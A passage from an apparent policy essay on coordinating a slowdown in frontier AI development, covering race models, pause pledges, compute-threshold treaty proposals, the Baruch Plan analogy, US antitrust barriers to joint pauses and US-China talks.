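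In a later model by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz reviews, closely matched rivals are also especially dangerous. Spending on safety can increase the risk in this model if it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, more safety always lowers the risk from the team that chooses it.

### Pledges, shared measures and chips

In mid-2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) sets out the company's conditions in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Several well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same terms, and each would have to be able to check on the others. They would also need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic argued that pausing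 alone "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

As with the Fermi-Rabi pledge, a company that does this loses little if the others refuse, but every company can wait for the others. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause, and no company paused. Felstead attributes this to the fact that none could be confident the others would follow.

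A shared measure could give everyone the same trigger. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are told and stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. Outsiders would need to run the tests, because a company whose own work would halt if its model failed would have a reason to test less rigorously. A published score such as OpenAI's perplexity measure also shows each company how close its rivals are, which could make a hostile race more dangerous if Armstrong and colleagues are right. Verifying that a rival has stopped requires less information than measuring how good its models are, so an agreement should rely on verification where possible. Checking computing power is the most practical way to do this as long as frontier training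 needs thousands of specialised chips.

Export controls could slow a rival without its agreement. In the race model, a leader with a wider lead can spend more time on safety, so the controls could reduce the risk. But nothing makes the leader use the extra time that way, and the controls may also increase enmity, which raises the risk. Hatz describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace" that tries to reduce these problems by combining restrictions on chips with domestic regulation and a broad sharing of AI's benefits. Countries outside the participating group would still depend on the goodwill of its members.

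### The Baruch Plan

Governments have tried to stop a race by treaty. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, countries would have handed nuclear technology to an international organisation, which would have controlled the raw materials and had a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted a ban first.

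Historians reviewed by Hatz give several reasons for the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They think the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons did better because by then each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

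They infer that an AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what they would gain from restraint. A superintelligence that nobody could control would threaten the country that built it as much as it threatened that country's rivals, so mutual vulnerability may already exist. But this vulnerability can support a treaty only if both governments believe it exists.

Zaidi and Dafoe also find it encouraging that, between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the bomb led serious people to consider proposals that would normally have seemed naive.

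### A draft agreement on superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher, Barnett and their colleagues published the most detailed proposal of this kind for AI. They think the only acceptable course is to prevent superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, which could later admit others. The agreement would sort training runs by their total computing:

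| Operations in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The coalition must approve and monitor the run |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The limits are strict because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the agreement would have prohibited it. The agreement would also have ruled out the largest Evo 2 model. People could keep using existing models.

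Member governments would locate existing AI chips using sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at half speed would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations, where training requires approval, and about four years to reach 10²⁴, where it is banned. Someone hiding 16 H100s could therefore train without the required approval but would struggle to complete a banned run.

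Like Barnett's later plan, the agreement would restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes verification harder. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this. The research restriction is probably the weakest part of the agreement, because an idea for a better algorithm can fit in a notebook and is harder to detect than a chip cluster, which uses a lot of electricity.

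Countries that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt their work. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

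Scher and colleagues admit that their plan has large downsides. People would lose beneficial AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, inspections might leak secrets, and the United States would give up its lead. Giving up the lead would address the Soviet objection to the Baruch Plan, but it makes the agreement harder to sell in Washington. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist yet, and offer a version that countries could adopt in stages. They thought their plan would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but warned that progress in AI could undermine it, and AI has advanced a great deal in the year since.

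Without a treaty, states might hold one another back by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that this works only if security at AI projects is strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage them. They rate the risk of war as high, both under this arrangement and if the United States runs a national project to win the race outright. The national project is the strategy in which building comes closest to stopping the rival, but it would have to keep its lead, control its own AI and turn the lead into lasting power over other countries without starting a war.

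### Whether companies may agree to slow down

Even an agreement to pause among American companies alone might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn some kinds of agreement without considering the justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output, which a joint pause would closely resemble.

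Felstead explains that the legal risk of a pause depends on its design. A company that pauses on its own is safe, because there is no agreement. A formal joint pause is the riskiest, and an arrangement in which each company separately hires the same auditor falls in between. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

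Safety may not be a defence either. When an engineers' association banned competitive bidding because it thought price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault" on the law's basic policy. A court might see catastrophic risk from AI differently, but a company that relied on that would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. The plaintiffs argue that the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several companies described "intense competitive pressure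 not to unilaterally slow" and asked for government support for a global effort.

Public approval of an essay seems weak evidence of a binding agreement. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. The plaintiffs don't object to companies slowing down individually or asking for regulation, so their argument should not apply to the halts and delays that OpenAI and Anthropic each chose that autumn.

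Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while Altman said companies need not wait for one. Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*), and the Trump administration called their request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

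Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. The Soviet Union raised the same objection to the Baruch Plan, that a freeze favors whoever is ahead. This is a good reason to let someone other than the leader set the terms of a slowdown, but it doesn't show that a slowdown is a bad idea.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts opposed a formal exemption for joint safety work but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. One expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Justice Department can also review a specific plan in advance and say whether it would object. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But Schnabel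 and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to protect cooperation on security risks.

Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test methods or incident reports. It offers less protection for a binding pause, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring every developer to stop at a given threshold, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The growth limits in the SAFE AI Act draft could work this way.

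### Washington and Beijing

A law binding American companies would not bind Chinese ones. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November. It is unclear whether it has met. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the two countries also agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Such a channel could keep an accident from becoming a conflict, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

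According to China's official account of the talks, described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The account also stresses human control. An official summary of a summit is weak evidence of what a government would give up, and preventing misuse is a smaller commitment than not building something. Still, the account suggests that Chinese leaders see some common interest.

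By November the two presidents had moved apart in public, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (19 November 2026). Xi's call may be partly tactical, since a country that is behind gains from slowing the one ahead. The United States could test this by using the dialogue to offer a specific, verifiable limit on training that would bind the United States only if China accepted it.
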